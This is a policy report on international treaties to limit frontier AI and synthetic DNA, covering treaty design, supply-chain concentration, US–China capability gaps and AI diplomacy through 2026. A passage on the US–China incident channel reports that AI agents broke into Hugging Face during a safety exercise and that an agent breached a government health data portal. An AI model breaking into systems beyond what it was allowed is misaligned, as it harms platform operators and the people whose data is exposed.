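| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | Five nuclear-armed states inside, four outside | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons | Partial: nuclear exports require inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states, and no agreed review since 2010 |
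| Test-Ban Treaty | 179 ratifications, not in force | Britain and France have ratified; the United States, Russia and China have not | Monitoring works, but on-site inspections cannot start | None | Tests on 10 occasions since 1996 |
| Ottawa treaty | 162, down from 166 | Mostly outside | Members report their own figures | None | More than 55 million mines destroyed, five withdrawals |

These four cases can't show that trade penalties made the difference, even though the treaty in the table with the strongest penalty did best. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also had a fund, a small number of large producers and affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and there is no way to test how it would have done without one of these. The four treaties were also chosen because each had a different outcome, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

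These treaties can disprove claims about what always happens. The test ban shows that states can restrain themselves without a treaty in force, and the landmine treaty shows that members may leave even after more than 25 years. The nuclear treaties show that nearly every government can support a treaty while the few that matter most stay out.

### Whom a treaty should wait for

If a treaty can take effect only after a list of indispensable states has ratified it, early joiners are not bound alone, but every state on the list gets a veto, and the risk of failure rises quickly as the list grows. If 44 states each had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10 percent. With three states, it would be 86 percent. Real decisions are linked, as Russia's response to the United States shows, but a long list is still far riskier than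 a short one. The test-ban list gave Egypt and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons, the same power to stop the treaty as the United States.

Letting a treaty enter into force once enough countries ratify it, whichever they are, avoids this problem but may achieve less than it seems to. If the test ban had needed only 65 ratifications, it would have entered into force long ago, and its members could have requested inspections of one another, but not of Russia, China or the United States.

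The choice therefore depends on whether a state gains from its own restraint when its rivals refuse to join. A country that screens its DNA orders gets some protection even if others do not, so willing states could begin a screening treaty and recruit the rest with trade limits and assistance, as the ozone treaty did. A government that limits its most advanced AI while its main rival does not may feel less safe. A treaty limiting advanced AI would probably have to name two or three states and take effect only once they had all joined. Those states could build the monitoring system in the meantime, as the CTBTO has done for the nuclear test ban.

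A threshold like Montreal's lies between these options, because it requires ratification by states that account for most of the activity but doesn't name them. It works less well if one state has more than a third of the activity, since that state then has a veto anyway. It also needs figures that governments accept. Consumption in 1986 was a reasonable guide to consumption in 1989, but shares of AI computing power could change substantially while states were still ratifying.

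Drafters also have to decide how easily members can leave. The test ban would allow a member to withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, as the Peace and Health Blog (2026) explains. The landmine treaty has the same notice period, which gives other states some time to prepare before a neighbour can rebuild a stock of mines. The first stage of training a frontier AI model takes weeks or months, so a state could give notice, prepare chips and data while still a member, and finish training soon after it left. A longer notice period would reduce that risk but would also make the states that matter most more reluctant to join.

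## How few states produce advanced AI and synthetic DNA

Negotiators who want a treaty to take effect only once the main producers have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did, must first identify those producers. For AI, the answer depends on the stage of production. The stages are making the machines that print circuits onto silicon, designing chips, manufacturing them, running data centres and training models.

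Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, split the AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers and recorded which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. The United States and China hold several positions in most or all layers, while many other countries appear in only one or two. A country counts as present whether it supplies most of an element or very little, so the report can't show which countries dominate. It does record where companies are based separately from where production takes place. Swiss companies supply nine elements, for example, but Switzerland produces only one, while Vietnam hosts production of four and Vietnamese companies supply one. A company's home government and the government where it produces might each be able to regulate the work, though neither connection guarantees control.

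### Machines, factories and designs

The supply chain for AI chips is narrowest at the start, where one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chip factories use to print their finest circuits. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, by the market commentator Shayne Heffernan, reports that ASML does not ship these machines to China but still sells some older ones there. Chinese factories make AI chips without EUV, so control over ASML's EUV machines gives control over the best AI chips but not all of them.

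TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. "Leading" here excludes the chips that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, makes for Huawei. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If so, SMIC has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

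American companies dominate the design of AI chips. The main dataset, *AI Chip Sales* from the research group Epoch AI, relies on company earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports because chip designers rarely publish unit sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists the designers covered as Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which leaves out Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Counting only those two companies, the American share would be about 96 percent, and including AMD, Google and Amazon would raise it.

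### Where the compute is

The newest national figures, from October 2026, are based on customs records and estimates of China's own production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures as relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips, but they were weaker on average.

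Customs records show where a chip went, but not who uses it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that Chinese companies have rented computing power in countries such as Singapore. Ownership data from Epoch AI show that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data to put China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power.

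Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* acknowledges that its ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI has estimated the smuggling in two ways, by tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and by studying their resale inside China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all China's compute, and including it in the ownership data would raise China's share from about 11 percent to about 16 percent. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

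An older dataset counts large clusters of chips instead. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the clusters in the dataset and China had 15 percent, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. The dataset covers only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that uses the data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

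Satellite images help check for large hidden sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and used the amount of heat they could remove to estimate how many chips the buildings could run. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably among the largest in China, but the biggest American site has about 14 times its capacity. With a range this wide, compliance with any agreement that allots computing power by percentage could be hard to verify.

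### Who trains the models

Frontier training is even more concentrated than compute. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models that Epoch AI considers notable, splitting a model's compute equally when several countries took part. By August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The total leaves out other models, and it relies on estimates because developers often keep their training compute secret.

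Simple counts of models suggest that more countries produce advanced AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts systems that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and assigns each to the country of its main developer. Training at that threshold can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many states can afford, so a country's presence in the count is no evidence that it could build a frontier model.

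### Synthetic DNA

Data on synthetic DNA are much poorer. Large providers operate in the United States, China and Europe. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies are American, for example, and GenScript has large production sites in China. But a company's nationality is a poor guide to how much DNA it makes in each country.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen orders, and the consortium claims that they hold about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This estimate comes from the industry itself, and the consortium has repeated it for years while prices fell and new firms entered. The figure also covers only whole genes, so it is a poor guide to the market for shorter strands, which a skilled customer can join together.

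Benchtop DNA synthesizers are even harder to track. Companies that have sold them include DNA Script in France, Telesis Bio in the United States and Kilobaser in Austria. Where the machines end up matters more than where they are made, because a buyer can use one for years without placing another order for DNA.

Berman repeats a ranking of demand from "some reports" that puts the United States, China, Japan, Britain and South Korea at the top. The ranking includes no percentages, and a state with many customers may not have many providers.

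### What two, five or ten states would cover

The table shows how much of each step an agreement would cover if it included the largest producers at that step. It counts fabrication and design under each company's home country.

| Step | Two states | Five states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 100% (Netherlands alone) | 100% | 100% |
| Leading AI chips, fabrication | Nearly all (Taiwan alone) | Nearly all | Nearly all |
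| AI chips, design | Nearly all (United States about 96%, China most of the rest) | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 82% (United States and China) | About 91% | About 96% |
| Training compute of notable models | Nearly all (United States and China) | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Synthetic DNA | No sound figure | No sound figure | No sound figure |

The compute figures for five and ten states are illustrative, because Epoch AI's headline numbers cover only the two leaders. They were calculated by assuming that the next three states hold half of the remaining 18 percent and the next eight hold four-fifths of it. Whatever the true split, expanding the agreement from two states to ten could add at most 18 percentage points. The same calculation isn't possible for DNA, because the ranking gives no percentages and the consortium total isn't broken down by country.

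The two leading countries differ from one step of the supply chain to the next. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training but none of the EUV machines and almost none of the leading chip fabrication. Covering the whole chain would require at least the United States, China, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and probably South Korea, whose companies lead in the memory that AI chips require. Taiwan would be hard to include because it cannot join even the Chemical Weapons Convention, and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty alongside it. The other parties would have to constrain TSMC indirectly, for instance through conditions on the foreign equipment in its factories.

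*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a larger group made up of NATO's members and China. This group would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. An agreement with more than thirty signatories would therefore still leave out Taiwan, the most important place for making chips, so the choice of members matters more than their number.

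### How far copies lag behind

The quickest way for outsiders to get a capable model is to download one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The comparison uses Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement put the lag at three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

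Open models may trail closed ones by more than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for. It found that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would make the true lag seven or eight months. The private tests may exaggerate the gap, since some testers rely on outside companies that may run open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. The lag is short by any of these estimates, and the open models are useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

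### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This average covers a longer period than the figure for open models, so the two aren't directly comparable. ChinaTalk adds two months in its own estimate because American companies often keep their best models in-house before releasing them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months.

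The gap looks trivial on other measures. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. With that difference, users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. But people choosing between everyday answers rarely test the skills that governments fear. The article also mentions a joint American and British assessment that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in hacking.

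The American lead is surprisingly short given the difference in compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio between the two countries as a whole at about 9 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the shortfall of six and a half months to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

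Distillation is one of several ways to follow the leading developers at lower cost. A developer that waits a few months can also buy the same training data at a fraction of the price and avoid methods that others have found not to work. American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, and examines how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

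Measurement may not settle how large a lead the United States would need before it found a slowdown acceptable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington this question and found that nobody had a clear answer. An agreement among producer states would require the American government to have one.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Outsiders can also wait until they can afford to train a model themselves. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, and better methods divide the cost of reaching the same ability by *g* every year. After *t* years, reaching that ability costs $1 billion / *gᵗ*. The cost falls to $10 million when *gᵗ* = 100, which takes log 100 / log *g* years.

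| Cost of matching the 2026 model | Gains of 3 times a year | Gains of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A $10 million training run would match the 2026 frontier by the middle of 2029 at the faster rate, and by early 2031 at the slower rate. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that, as could almost any government.

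Both rates are assumptions. The real wait could be longer because the table includes only the cost of one successful run, not the cost of the staff and failed experiments that precede it. Progress might also slow if an agreement restricted the companies that run the most large experiments, since developers find better methods partly through those experiments. Cheaper chips would make the wait shorter than the table suggests, because it counts only better methods.

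Meanwhile, the leaders would keep advancing unless an agreement stopped them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so an outsider who matched the 2026 frontier in 2029 would probably still be far behind. That lag would ease fears about military dominance, which depends on who is ahead, but not fears that a model could help someone make a virus, because a model that could do that in 2026 could still do it in 2029.

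### Whether the producers would be enough

At present, hardly anyone outside the United States and China could train a frontier model. Outsiders would need many chips, which a few states could refuse to sell them. This concentration is the strongest argument for a producer agreement, and it fits Barrett's model when the model allows states to differ in size.

An agreement might also slow the spread of the technology. If followers make much of their progress by copying the leaders, they will progress more slowly when the leaders stop releasing stronger models. ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to China and concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the American advantage in compute is worth more than a lead of a few months. If they are right, the United States risks less by trying an agreement than its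 government tends to assume, though it also has less need for one.

Sceptics can object that production figures miss outsiders who download or steal a finished model. Parrack accepts this point, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or distil the models. Chips spread too, as the smuggling estimates suggest, and the Trump administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 to Chinese companies in six months. A new producer could appear quickly. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and recommends four months' notice for withdrawal so that members could respond if an outsider obtained enough chips.

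The two sides are mostly describing different ways to get the same model. On the assumptions in the table, an agreement among producers could delay an outsider who must train one from scratch by roughly two and a half to four years. It would delay an outsider who can download an equivalent by only a few months. A limit on training would therefore need to come with rules on publishing weights and protecting them from theft. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* observes that most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the extra rules need not require many more members. If the two governments agree before anyone builds a model with a particular dangerous ability, they can delay its appearance, but once someone has published its weights, they can restrain only its successors.

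### Why DNA calls for more members

A state needs far less money to start producing synthetic DNA than to start producing advanced AI. Berman cites a forecast that gene synthesis will bring in about $10.6 billion worldwide by 2030. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. If a few governments made DNA screening expensive, new providers could set up in other countries for a tiny fraction of what a frontier AI developer needs.

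A high market share also gives less protection in DNA synthesis. Even if the consortium is right that its members hold 80 percent of capacity, and every member screens perfectly, the other 20 percent may include providers that don't screen, and a determined attacker needs only one of them.

Synthetic DNA is easier to control than AI in one respect, because a provider has to physically make each order. A provider that starts screening can refuse dangerous orders from then on, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Benchtop machines weaken this advantage because they let users make DNA themselves.

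The five states with the greatest demand could still use their buying power to press providers to screen, as in the clubs that Berman recommends. But providers that sell mainly to other states would lose little by refusing, and an attacker would look for them. A DNA agreement could therefore start with the large buyers and producers, but it would have to add states as production spread and cover the makers of benchtop machines from the beginning.

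## What states have agreed on AI so far

An agreement among the producers of frontier AI would need both the United States and China. Since 2023 the two governments have had several chances to help write international rules on AI, and what they signed or refused to sign is a better guide to what they might agree to in future than their general statements of support. Both have been willing to talk and to endorse principles, but neither has yet accepted a binding international limit on how it develops or uses AI.

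### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first AI treaty intended to bind its parties, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed early in 2025.

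The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it by the middle of 2025, and it was still not in force at the end of that year. Slow ratification is normal. The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost four years to reach its first 65 ratifications, though that is far more than the five this convention needs.

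States that join the convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. They must also give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, set up national oversight and report to the other parties. The convention has no inspectors or penalties.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI exempts much of what worries governments about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without the convention clearly applying.

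The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but it also lets each state choose whether to apply the same rules to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". This option was a compromise with American negotiators, who had wanted to leave private companies out. The compromise resembles the weakened Mediterranean clean-up plan that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

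China could not easily join the convention, because states that took no part in the negotiations can accede only by invitation after it is in force, and every existing party must consent. The convention may help European countries and their partners align their laws on AI and human rights, but it is a poor starting point for an agreement on training frontier AI models.

### Declarations at the AI summits

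Governments have also held a series of AI summits, each ending with non-binding declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific promise. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the level at which a model's risks would become severe without extra safeguards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

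In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI. This time China joined, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

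The number of states endorsing the summit declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi as the subject moved from AI's dangers to its benefits. That fits the argument that states join most readily when an agreement requires little of them, though India also invited many more developing countries than Britain had. The declarations are better evidence of what governments wanted to discuss than of what they would do. The United States lost nothing by refusing to sign in Paris and took on no commitments by endorsing the declaration in New Delhi.

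### A UN panel without powers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. They may not prescribe policy, and their work does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and others to exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

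The Assembly set up both bodies without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Assembly decides by majority, so the United States could not stop it from setting up the panel. But a majority vote there does not bind states that disagree, so the Assembly cannot impose obligations on the United States. The panel could still be useful, because an assessment that both Chinese and American scientists accepted would reduce the uncertainty that makes cooperation harder. It is unclear whether Washington would accept an assessment from a panel it voted against.

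### Shrinking support for principles on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military uses of AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the more than 80 states present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

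The 2026 declaration was not binding and did not require states to give up any weapons. It affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and it called on states to keep clear chains of command, test their systems, train the people who use them and, where security allowed, share information about national oversight.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. This explains why governments would resist real limits better than it explains why some refused a text that contained so few. Some may have feared that voluntary principles would later become the basis for binding ones. The change of US administration probably mattered too, because the United States had endorsed both earlier texts.

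### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by 2026. Before the parties met in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, asked for binding rules within a year. It also wanted a ban on using autonomous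 weapons against people, according to Mother Jones.

Nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules, Mother Jones reports, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. On Saturday 21 November the parties agreed to two more years of talks and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will bind states.

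Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, though she admitted that others would view it less favourably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Supporters of a treaty can build on the mandate's reference to a possible accord, but opponents have two more years to develop the weapons.

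Without the consensus rule, the supporters could probably have adopted a treaty. Under the usual two-thirds rule, they would have needed at most 86 of the 128 parties, and they had nearly 100. But the treaty would have lacked the United States, Russia and Israel. States can still adopt a treaty without consensus, as they did with landmines, and they have a larger majority to draw on outside Geneva. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

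Talks that require consensus can still produce binding rules. In 1995 the parties to the same convention agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. No army depended on those lasers, but armies already value autonomy in weapons. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres of an attack, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts. The main possessors of chemical weapons also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had largely lost interest in the weapons. This pattern suggests that the parties to the Geneva talks are running out of time, because armies will find it harder to give up autonomous weapons once they have built their tactics around them.

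### The US–China agreement of September 2026

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports. President Biden's officials had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but the two countries did not hold a second round before he left office.

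President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own account of what the presidents agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

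The accounts also use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless here, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need one definition that both governments accepted.

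The White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

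In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country was a likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital as another possible trigger.

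Such incidents have already happened. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. A channel for such explanations would benefit both countries without slowing their AI development, so it is much easier to agree on than limits on that development.

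The channel could still fail when the two governments need it. A state that reports an incident reveals something about its models and their weaknesses, and Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. One side might also not answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

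### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the US and China planned to share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

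Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

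The American side described more ambitious results the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

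No written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. The same article says Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the new understanding would cover far more operations than the 2024 agreement but is less precise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

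Bessent described this understanding a day before the Geneva talks ended without binding rules. The United States could support human control in Shenzhen and oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva without contradicting itself, because a general who approves an offensive satisfies Bessent's condition even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets.

The presidents' meeting was separate from the dialogue promised in September. United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the dialogue's next round for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place, or what it produced. They may have met without publicity or postponed the round.

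Relations had worsened by then. On 30 November the Trump administration warned American companies about growing risks in China, and the next day China accused the administration of "smearing" it, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Because the AI talks run through the trade negotiations, a trade dispute could easily interrupt them. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

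### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything that would "control or stifle" it. He calls the technology almost completely good but adds that "we have to watch it." His offer of guardrails with Xi fits this position if he objects mainly to rules that other countries would help to write. Guardrails that slowed American companies would be hard to reconcile with it, since his administration treats their lead as a defence. Bessent called keeping that lead the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

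China presents itself as the supporter of international governance. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. In November 2026 it and the Netherlands issued a joint statement backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site ElBalad (2026). The statement also called for dialogue on export controls. Besides its interest in the rules, China had a commercial reason to seek good relations with the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based.

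China has given up little so far by supporting international coordination on AI. The UN bodies it favours cannot limit its AI companies, and it declined to endorse the military declarations of 2024 and 2026. Xi's call for human control does not commit China to developing AI more slowly. China would also have reason to distrust an agreement that froze Chinese and American AI at their current levels, because that would preserve the American lead.

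| Agreement or declaration | United States | China | Legal force | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None | Cooperate on understanding risks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Took no part | Binding once ratified and in force | Manage AI's risks to human rights |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | None | Principles for open and inclusive AI |
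| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–26 | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | None | Annual reports and meetings |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | None | Human responsibility, testing and training |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None | Spread the benefits of AI |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Apparently none | Dialogue and incident channel |
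| Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | Accepted after opposing binding rules | Accepted | No limits on weapons | Work on a possible accord by 2028 |

### Two readings of the refusals

Sceptics can read this history as proof that binding rules are out of reach. The one binding treaty has broad exemptions and had not entered into force more than a year after it opened for signature. The United States and China both declined to endorse even voluntary principles on military AI. Even when the two met alone, they agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

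The other reading is that the main powers make progress when they meet alone. The autonomous weapons talks have lasted more than a decade and led to a mandate to continue them. The United States and China publicly promised joint guardrails about two months after their first dialogue under Trump. They could also discuss incidents and military command without having to satisfy more than a hundred other governments.

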